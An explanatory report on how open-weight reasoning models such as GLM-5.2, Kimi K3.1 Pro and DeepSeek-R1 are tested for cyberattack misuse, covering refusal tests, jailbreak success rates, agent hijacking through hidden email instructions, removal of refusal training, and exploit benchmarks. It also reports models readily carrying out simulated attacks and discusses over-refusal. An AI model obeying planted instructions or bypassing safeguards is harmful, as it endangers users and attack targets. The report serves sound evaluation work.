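# Openly Released Reasoning Models and Cyberattacks: How Misuse Risk Is Evaluated

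## Openly released reasoning models and how they could help an attacker

Most of the leading large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude, are closed, which means the developer keeps the model on its own servers and people send it requests over the internet. Others are open-weight, which means the developer has published the model itself as a file anyone can download, run and change. Many of the strongest open-weight models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and they have become good at the kind of problem involved in computer hacking. Government institutes, companies and academics test them for this ability. These tests matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot watch what people do with it, cut off a user who attacks a hospital, or take the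 model back.

### Weights, and what publishing them allows

A model's weights are the numbers that determine what it produces from a given input, so anyone who has the trained weights has the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training feeds the network a vast number of examples and adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes.

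Kimi K3, an openly released model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). No ordinary laptop could hold that in memory, so running the largest models requires owning or renting suitable servers, which many people can still do.

A user who has a model's weights can run it privately, study its internals, share copies and train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Most reasons for doing so are harmless. A law firm can keep its clients' documents in-house, and a developer can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. Users may also want a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives this reason in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July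 2026).

The same permanence is the main worry. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. If testers had found something similar in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could not have undone the release in this way. Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their weights, can delete its own copy of a model. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined one can find a copy elsewhere.

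People often loosely call such models "open source". De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the training data and code, which most developers do not release. Licences differ too. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released its GLM-5.2 model under the permissive MIT licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 added the condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name.

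An attacker needs only the weights, and a licence will do little to restrain someone who is already breaking the law. Access to the training data matters more to evaluators. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Outsiders cannot check this claim directly without the training data, so they can only test the model.

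### Reasoning and tool use

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it gives a final answer. Developers produce this behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The method works especially well where a program can check the result, as with a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests. A model that writes several pages before answering needs more computing power to run. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an open-weight model that uses this approach and performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks.

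Hacking suits the approach rather well. Breaking into a computer system usually takes a long series of guesses, most of them wrong, and the result of each guess determines what is worth trying next. Success is also often easy to check, for example by seeing whether a program crashed.

However, a model cannot test a guess by reasoning alone; it needs tools. An agent is a model inside software that lets it run commands, open files or browse the web, and then act on the results, for hundreds of steps if necessary. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents in simulated attacks issued irrelevant commands, lost track of how far the operation had got, and failed to recover from simple errors. These are mostly failures to sustain a long task and have little to do with gaps in security knowledge.

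Developers are trying hard to fix these failures for ordinary commercial reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists long-running agent work among the targets. A model that can keep working on a software project for a day has much of the ability needed for a long intrusion, whether or not anyone trained it to hack.

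### Which safeguards survive a download

Suppose a user gives a model the code behind a company's login page and asks it to find a security flaw and write a short program proving that the flaw is real.

On a closed service, this request meets several obstacles. The provider has an account on file for the user. A classifier, a smaller program trained to spot dangerous content, may screen the request before it reaches the model, and a second classifier may check the answer before it reaches the user. The model itself may decline, because its developer trained it to refuse some requests. The provider also keeps logs, so if the same user sends in the login pages of forty different companies over a month, someone may notice and close the account.

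Of these safeguards, only the trained tendency to refuse is in the weights, which makes it a model-level safeguard. The account checks, classifiers, monitoring and bans are system-level safeguards, which are part of the service around the model.

If the user instead downloads an open-weight model to a rented server and sends the same request, there is no account to close and nobody reads the logs. The model may still refuse, because its refusal training is part of the weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. Casper and colleagues think it is worthwhile for developers to publish a classifier alongside the weights, though users can leave it switched off. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with cleverly worded requests than other Chinese open-weight models, but that users who host it themselves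 can still get around its safeguards.

Open-weight models sometimes run with protections. Moonshot offers Kimi through its own website, and other companies host open models for paying customers. Any of these services can add filters and ban users. Bengio and colleagues also expect that many people will lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards. But these protections only cover people who use the hosted services or leave the safeguards in place, and a serious attacker has strong reasons to avoid them.

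Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Casper and colleagues report that filtering a whole field of science from the training data can protect a model more durably than refusals do. They leave open whether this can work for hacking, where dangerous and useful skills are so closely intertwined. Moonshot's cut to its hacking data was an attempt of this sort. Even so, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model matched a leading closed model from June on three simulated networks.

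### The stages of an attack and three kinds of help

Most accounts of a cyberattack divide it into stages. The attackers study a target and look for a weakness, which may be a software flaw or an employee who will open a malicious email. They then prepare a way to use that weakness. Code that takes advantage of a software flaw is called an exploit. Once they get in, they keep and extend their access until they can do what they came for, such as stealing data or locking an organisation's files for ransom.

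A model could help at any of these stages, and in quite different ways. It may provide information, such as an explanation of how a type of flaw works or what an error message means. This kind of help is the closest to what a textbook or search engine already provides, though a model will answer follow-up questions and fit its explanation to the specific case.

A model may also write the material used in an attack. De Gregorio describes models that draft persuasive phishing messages tailored to the recipient, and that write, debug and adapt malicious programs. The user then needs less skill, because the model supplies a finished product.

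With an agent, the user names a goal and the software carries out the steps. The attacker's own skill matters least here, and the number of attacks one person can run depends more on the computing bill than on working hours. Bengio and colleagues single out the removal of this human bottleneck as the way attacks could reach a much larger scale. They also wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet reported an AI system conducting a real attack from start to finish without human involvement.

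Each form of help needs its own test, since we can infer little about one from results for another. De Gregorio cites DeepSeek-R1's score of over 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive security knowledge as a sign of danger, while granting that such tests have limits. These limits are serious because a high score shows that the model has information to give, but not that it can write a working exploit, let alone use one.

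### Dual use

A thief and the company's own security engineer could both make the request about the login page, in the same words. Security staff look for flaws so that they can repair them, and organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems for the same reason. A program that demonstrates a flaw often persuades a busy manager to pay for the repair. Researchers call such abilities dual-use because they serve both attack and defence.

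AI systems already do this work for defenders. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine, and in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. A model that refused all such tasks would be harder to misuse but much less useful to the people who protect networks. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders.

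The wording of a request reveals little about its purpose, so it helps to know who is asking and what else they have asked for. Developers of closed models can find this out. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The developer of an open-weight model has to make one decision for all future users before seeing any of their requests. Z.ai faced that decision with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It warned that the model was very capable at finding and exploiting flaws, then held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

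### The models in question

Most of the evidence concerns eight releases. Seven of them come from Chinese companies.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Weights published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss (120b and 20b) | OpenAI | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | April 2026 |
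| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | After a two-week delay |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | October 2026 | Early November 2026 |

The gap between the last two columns is new and useful. Until the weights are released, the model runs only on its developer's service, so a bad test result can still affect the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because a release is irreversible, every step before it matters more. For Kimi K3, the gap lasted eleven days. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights were released, but they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

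### Who does the testing, and what they ask

CAISI, the other party to that assessment, is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered software engineering, science, mathematics and political censorship as well as security. AISI has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. Outside government, the research organisation Epoch AI combines results into an index of cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses this index to compare open and closed models. Universities build many of the tests, and security companies run their own. Developers also test their own models, which they know best, but they have an obvious interest in the outcome.

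Whether a model would help an attacker or refuse is a separate question from whether it could help if it tried, and the two are easy to confuse. In the assessment of Kimi K3, for example, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks that the testers set, but it performed well below the best closed models. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure ability alone, so the comparison does not show what a member of the public would get from those models.

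Whether attackers would gain from an openly released model depends on people as well as the model. The most direct way to find out is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Evaluators use the term "marginal risk" for what open release adds to what attackers can already do with existing models, tools and knowledge. No test of a single model can measure marginal risk, because it depends on what else is available when the weights come out.

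## Willingness to help: what refusal tests measure

The simplest way to find out whether a model would help an attacker is to send it a set of harmful requests and count how many it answers instead of refusing. The share it answers is its compliance rate, so a model that answers 6 of 30 requests has a rate of 20%. Researchers often call a similar figure the "attack success rate" when they have also tried to get the model past its refusals.

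Compliance rates are easy to misread. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered 0.3% of openly harmful requests in one group's tests and accepted every task in another's. Both results are probably right, because the two groups asked for help in very different ways.

### How a refusal test works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a fairly typical design. CAISI prepared 30 requests for help with hacking, including planning attacks, writing exploits, sabotage and getting past common defences. Every request had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Much of hacking is dual-use, so without such a purpose it would be hard to say whether the model should refuse.

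For each request, the evaluators send one message and the model replies once. This makes it easy to put the same requests to many models, but it doesn't test how a model responds when a persistent user asks again or tries a different approach.

Evaluators then have to decide which replies count as help. Some replies are plain refusals, but others lecture the user and then provide part of what they asked for. CAISI had other language models grade the replies and counted only those graded "fully compliant". A looser standard would have produced higher compliance rates from the same replies, which is one reason to be careful when comparing rates from different organisations.

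The evaluators then repeat the requests with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported each model's compliance rate under the one that worked best against it. This is more realistic than using the same jailbreak on every model, because an attacker would also look for one that works.

Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks and reporting its score on the same requests tends to overstate how well it works, because the highest of 30 noisy measurements is usually helped by luck. If all 30 jailbreaks really succeeded 10% of the time, and their results were independent, the best of them would usually appear to succeed on at least 20% of 30 requests. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI describes doing so in another part of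 the same assessment, but not for this test.

A jailbroken model may also accept a request and then produce nothing useful. CAISI therefore scored each reply separately for detail, based on the share of a list of relevant keywords it contained. This identifies empty answers, but a reply can use all the right terms and still describe something that would not work.

A low compliance rate can mean that a model refuses too much. A model that refused every question about computers would get the best possible score, 0%, because a test made up only of openly malicious requests does not measure how often a model turns down legitimate work.

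### Misuse and hijacking

In a refusal test, the user has bad intentions. Hijacking is a different problem, in which an outsider takes control of an honest user's agent. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise their email, and one message might contain hidden instructions to send the worker's passwords to a stranger. If the agent follows those instructions, the stranger has hijacked it and the worker is the victim.

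CAISI tests for this by running agents in a simulated office and planting hostile instructions among made-up emails, calendars and documents. None of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted this system longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American models. The search covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

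DeepSeek's models did much worse a year earlier. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in this way. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious programs and gave away login details.

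Press coverage tends to confuse hijacking with compliance with malicious requests. TechRepublic covered the whole evaluation under the headline *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, but only hijacking involves hacking the model's user. A model that complies with malicious requests makes it easier to hack other people. Someone who downloads a model to attack a company has little reason to care whether strangers could hijack it. Businesses that build products on the model care a great deal, so a good hijacking score should reassure them, but it shouldn't reassure anyone worried about misuse.

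### The tests of DeepSeek-R1

Shortly after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested it on 50 requests drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime. A program searched for jailbreaks that would get the model to answer. Software flagged refusals, and people checked the apparent successes. The program succeeded on all 50 requests, an attack success rate of 100%.

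Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, a closed reasoning model, gave harmful answers to 26% of the requests. Futurism reported a figure of 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. On 50 requests, those percentages come to 13 and 48 harmful answers.

The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview is far too wide to be chance, but DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 differed by only two requests, which could easily be chance. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, may have damaged the model's safety. However, Llama 3.1 did about as badly without being a reasoning model, and o1-preview is a reasoning model that did much better. It seems at least as likely that DeepSeek put little work into refusals. The test measured only the models' behavior, so it could not settle what caused it.

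The result is also weaker evidence about hacking than the headline figure suggests. If HarmBench's seven categories were equal in size, only about seven of the 50 requests would have concerned cybercrime. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result. Its article recommends that companies buy protection from outside suppliers and mentions its own product, AI Defense.

CAISI's broader evaluation that September compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic reported that, in the same evaluation, the DeepSeek models complied with 95% to 100% of requests about phishing, malicious software and similar subjects when public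 jailbreaks were used, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

NIST's 94% is in one respect worse for DeepSeek than Cisco's 100%, because NIST reached its figure with a single well-known technique, while Cisco's program could keep searching for something that worked.

NIST's announcement gives the percentages without the number of requests behind them, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. Still, a gap of 94% to 8% would be convincing even with a few dozen requests. The announcement also has an openly political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

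The cause of the gap is less clear. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, with no classifiers or monitoring around them. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so evaluators can normally reach those models only through a service that may have such protections, which could explain some of the gap. However, gpt-oss is also open-weight. If it was among the models behind the 5% to 12% range, then developers can train an open-weight model to keep refusing under common jailbreaks.

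### GLM-5.2 in two kinds of test

By July 2026, when CAISI tested GLM-5.2, results for Chinese models had become more mixed. Z.ai had published no safeguard results of its own, so CAISI's are the main evidence.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of the 30 public jailbreaks. Any bias from selecting the most effective jailbreak would have raised the measured compliance rate, so the true rate may be even lower. The jailbreaks also tended to make the model's answers less detailed. These results suggest that someone who made a malicious request and then tried jailbreaks from the internet would usually have gotten little help.

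CAISI then gave the model 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a set of exercises that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. In each task, the model works as an agent with up to 300 messages. It receives a version of V8 with a known flaw and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI normally uses ExploitBench to measure skill, but here it counted how many messages passed before the model refused or a safeguard stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

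CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". In other words, the model had learned to react to stated bad intentions, and the exploit tasks included none. This reading is sensible because building an exploit for a patched flaw is ordinary work for a security researcher, and Z.ai may well have wanted its model to do it.

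In explaining the cyber safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic writes that it wants defenders to be able to use its models to scan their own code. Anthropic can check who is asking, but a downloaded model can respond only to the wording of a request, so an attacker who doesn't mention the attack can get the same response as a researcher.

Wording may not be the whole explanation, because CAISI's two tests also differed in form. The malicious requests were single questions, while the exploit tasks were long sessions in which the model ran commands and read the results. A model that learned to refuse mainly from examples of conversation might be less likely to refuse in the middle of a technical job, whatever purpose the user had stated. CAISI's assessment reports only malicious questions and neutral agent tasks, so its results fit either explanation. An evaluator could separate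 the two by adding a malicious purpose to the exploit tasks and by asking single questions about exploits with no purpose given. If the model refused the exploit tasks once they came with a malicious purpose, the difference would come from the wording.

If wording is the cause, refusals mostly stop people who say what they intend to do, but if the form of the task is the cause, even those people might get help from an agent.

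### What ten tasks can show

The model never refused, but with only ten tasks, its true refusal rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). If the model refuses a share *r* of all tasks like these, the chance that it accepts ten in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰, which is about 5% when *r* is 26%. The bound excludes higher rates because they would make ten acceptances even less likely.

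The bound shrinks as the sample grows. It would be about 10% with no refusals in 30 tasks and about 3% with none in 100. By the same arithmetic, 50 successes out of 50 in Cisco's test mean the true success rate was probably at least 94%.

All of this assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work we care about, but the ExploitBench tasks all involve the same program and the same kind of assignment. If GLM-5.2 accepts one, it will very likely accept the next, so ten acceptances are weaker evidence of its willingness to help with hacking in general than ten acceptances of unrelated tasks would be. The model might accept every browser exploit task and still refuse to break into a company's network. Running more tasks from the same set would lower the calculated bound but wouldn't show whether the model accepts other kinds of hacking tasks.

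Even so, GLM-5.2's ten acceptances in a row are evidence that it does not usually refuse to build exploits. A model that refused half of such tasks would accept ten in a row less than once in a thousand times.

### GLM-5.3 and the Kimi and DeepSeek models

Later tests of other models help more than extra ExploitBench tasks would, because different organisations ran them with different requests. The results for GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, were much worse than those for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work. If these figures are right, that work did not make the refusals hard to bypass.

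Fasano and colleagues published their analysis through Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and competes with Z.ai. Anthropic also had a policy to defend, since it had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, its own model with similar abilities. A finding that a rival released such a model "without meaningful safeguards" serves Anthropic's interests. The researchers do acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

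These interests are a reason to look closely at the comparison with Claude. Anthropic uses safeguards around the model as well as refusals trained into it, so the comparison does not show which company trained its model better. It may still fairly represent what an attacker would face with each model. The evidence also does not establish that Z.ai's refusals got worse between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because CAISI and Anthropic used different requests and different methods to try to get past the refusals.

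FAR.AI, a research organisation that stress-tests AI models, found the same weakness in models from two other Chinese companies. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or weapons such as chemical and biological ones, but that attempts to bypass its safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests, and with up to 99.4% of requests once the researchers had bypassed its safeguards.

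A tester who had sent only direct requests would have called both models very safe. The refusal rate for direct requests is a poor guide to how a model behaves when someone tries to get around its refusals, so a developer that publishes only this rate leaves out the more important number.

The FAR.AI tests mix hacking with other dangers, which can be misleading because models refuse more often in some fields than in others. GLM-5.2, for instance, refused most malicious hacking requests but answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. The mixing makes little difference for DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its bypass rate was at least 98% in every field tested.

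On agent tasks, Moonshot's models gave the same result as GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks that UK AISI and CAISI set, though the two institutes did not report a count of refusals. In December 2026, AISI published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated company networks. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model refused none of the tasks and AISI did not need a jailbreak.

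Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly every direct request for harmful help but carried out simulated attacks without objecting. CAISI had found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, but Kimi comes from a different company, and the tasks it was given went well beyond writing a single exploit. The GLM-5.2 result is now hard to dismiss as a quirk of ten browser exercises.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI accessed Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service, as Moonshot had released it. If the service had system-level safeguards, they did not stop the tasks.

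A more charitable explanation for the lack of refusals is that the models recognised the tests as exercises, which they could reasonably take part in. The networks were simulations cut off from the internet, similar to those security students often practise on. Evaluators cannot tell from a count of refusals whether a model complied for this reason or would attack a real hospital just as readily. To find out, they would need to vary how real the target looked and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

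### Why the rate is only a lower bound

Suppose a model complies with 5% of malicious requests, even under the best public jailbreak. If the model is closed, this is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker could get from the service, at least until someone finds a better jailbreak. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment notes that tests of this kind measure misuse through prompting alone, and that people who hold a model's weights can also remove its refusals. CAISI did not test any model altered in that way. For an open-weight model, the true ease of misuse is therefore at least as high as the measured rate and may be far higher.

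The measured rate also goes out of date. Anthropic invites security researchers to report jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5, and can then strengthen its service. Copies of GLM-5.2 will stay as they are, so they can only become easier to misuse as people discover new jailbreaks.

The compliance rate is not a lower bound on harm, since a model that agrees to every request but knows nothing about computers would have a rate of 100%.

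Refusal rates are still worth measuring for open-weight models, partly because many people will never alter a model. Refusals like those of GLM-5.2 may well deter someone who asks for help with a crime on impulse. They are much less likely to stop someone who knows enough to request a technical task without giving the reason.

How easily refusals can be removed hardly matters for such a person. A model that already accepts nearly every exploit task has few refusals to remove, so even a perfect method of protecting them against tampering would not help much. To prevent this use, a developer would first have to decide that the model should refuse exploit work, and accept that this would also hinder defenders.

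Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's abilities, it left the model's trained refusals in place, so any task the model declined would have counted as a failure. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit tasks, so its low score on ExploitBench, about 21% of the available marks, probably fairly reflects what it could do in that set-up.

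## Skill on separate hacking tasks: what benchmark scores measure

Evaluators measure hacking skill mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Each task covers one piece of an attack, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing an exploit for a flaw someone else found. The model works as an agent, and a program usually checks the result, so a fluent but wrong answer gets no credit.

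Models with the same benchmark score can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and competent testers can get very different scores for the same model.

### Four test formats

AISI compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, which it grades by the experience a person would need to solve them. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten years. The tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Each model gets five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) per attempt.

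AISI reports the average success rate. The expert-level sample is small. Eight tasks with five attempts each make 40 attempts, so one extra success raises the score by 2.5 points. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a suite of 95 tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of the hardest tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 68.6%. Those figures would match 25 and 24 successes in 35 attempts, so the two models may differ by a single success.

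CAISI developed CTF-Archive from 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges on a training platform that Arizona State University built. In each challenge, the model has to break a small system to recover a hidden string of text, the "flag", which proves that it succeeded. CAISI reports the share of challenges the model solves and gives no partial credit.

*CyberGym* (2025) tests models on 1,507 flaws from 188 real software projects. The model gets a description of a flaw and the program's code, and has to produce an input that reproduces the flaw. This is closer to professional work than a puzzle designed to be solvable, but an input that crashes the program usually counts as a success, even though crashing a program falls far short of controlling it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is a broader version with 920 flaws, in which agents also have to discover and repair flaws.

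*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the source of the browser tasks that GLM-5.2 never refused, focuses on what a model can do after causing a crash. It sets 16 milestones for each of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and groups them into five levels of severity. At the lowest level, the model's code only reaches the faulty part of V8. At the second, it triggers the flaw. At the third, it gains limited control inside V8's protective boundary, and at the fourth, it gains control beyond that boundary. At the highest level, it can take over the program and run code of the attacker's choice. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches.

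ExploitBench gives the model the patch for each flaw, so it measures how well the model could attack people who have not yet installed an update. It provides little evidence about whether the model could find a flaw nobody knew about.

### Scores for open and closed models

The table combines CAISI's July 2026 results with those on Z.ai's page for its own model, *GLM-5.3*. A dash marks a missing score.

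| Model | Weights | CTF-Archive (CAISI) | ExploitBench (CAISI) | ExploitBench (Z.ai) | CyberGym (Z.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | – | – | 54.4% | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 39.3% | 21.4% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | – | – | 32.2% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 32% | – | – | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | Closed | 48.4% | 38.1% | 40.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 70.5% | 40.7% | – | – |
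| Mythos Preview | Closed | 65.6% | 57.2% | – | – |
| Fable 5 | Closed | – | – | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | – | – | 76.5% | 83.6% |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from part of the test, and Z.ai used an August update of that model. Z.ai attributes the 78.0% and 83.8% scores to Anthropic's Fable 5, but Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, attribute them to Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts.

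The models rank differently on different benchmarks. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by five points on CTF-Archive and lost to it by more than 16 on ExploitBench, so solving security puzzles and building browser exploits are at least partly separate skills. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5.

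GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score. Z.ai built both models on the same base model, so the whole gain came from later training. The company writes that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

Outside tests support Z.ai's numbers. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI gave it about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That article is mainly about tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute (a separate body from the UK's AISI), which put GLM-5.3 at 52.1%.

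### What an average hides

In the joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, eight points more than GLM-5.2. But it did not reach the most severe milestone, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

An average over milestones does not show whether a model made some progress on every task or completed a few. Each of the 41 tasks, one per flaw, has 16 milestones. A model that reached five milestones on every task would score 31% without completing any exploit, while one that reached all 16 on 13 tasks and none on the rest would score 32% and complete 13 exploits.

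Someone with no expertise can do little with a partial exploit, but an expert may save work by finishing it by hand. The number of complete exploits is therefore a better guide to what a model could do on its own, while the average score better indicates how much work it might save an expert.

Even with a score of zero out of 41, Kimi K3's true success rate on tasks like these could be as high as 7%, by the same calculation used earlier for GLM-5.2's refusals.

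GLM-5.3, by contrast, reached the highest severity level on eight tasks in the Japanese institute's test, which ran each task once. On seven of those tasks, it could run code of its choice. Those seven exploits earned 112 of its roughly 342 points, about a third. GLM-5.2 reached the highest level on no tasks and Opus 4.8 on one. From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, the score rose from 21% to 52%, and the number of complete exploits rose from zero to seven.

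The improvement was fast. When Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in the spring of 2026, only GPT-5.5 completed an exploit, for one flaw, using OpenAI's own agent software. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview completed exploits for 18 flaws that spring. GLM-5.1, the open-weight model from Z.ai among the eight, got past triggering the flaw on only three tasks, even counting the best of three runs. GLM-5.3 did so on 31 tasks in a single run.

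Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview by counting complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 56. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a count of working exploits is less open to interpretation than most measures.

A complete exploit in this test is only part of a real attack. The Japanese institute points out that the test runs V8 by itself, whereas a real browser surrounds it with further protections. Lee and Brumley also leave out the work of making an exploit reliable when the target's exact software version is unknown, and of getting it past security software. They warn against reading their scores as the success rate of real attacks.

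### One scale for several tests

CAISI uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams, to combine its tests into a single measure of ability. If two students each score 60% on different exams, their scores alone don't show who is better. But if enough students take overlapping sets of questions, an examiner can simultaneously estimate how hard each question was and how able each student was.

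CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (δ), p is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a large table of models' results on tasks.

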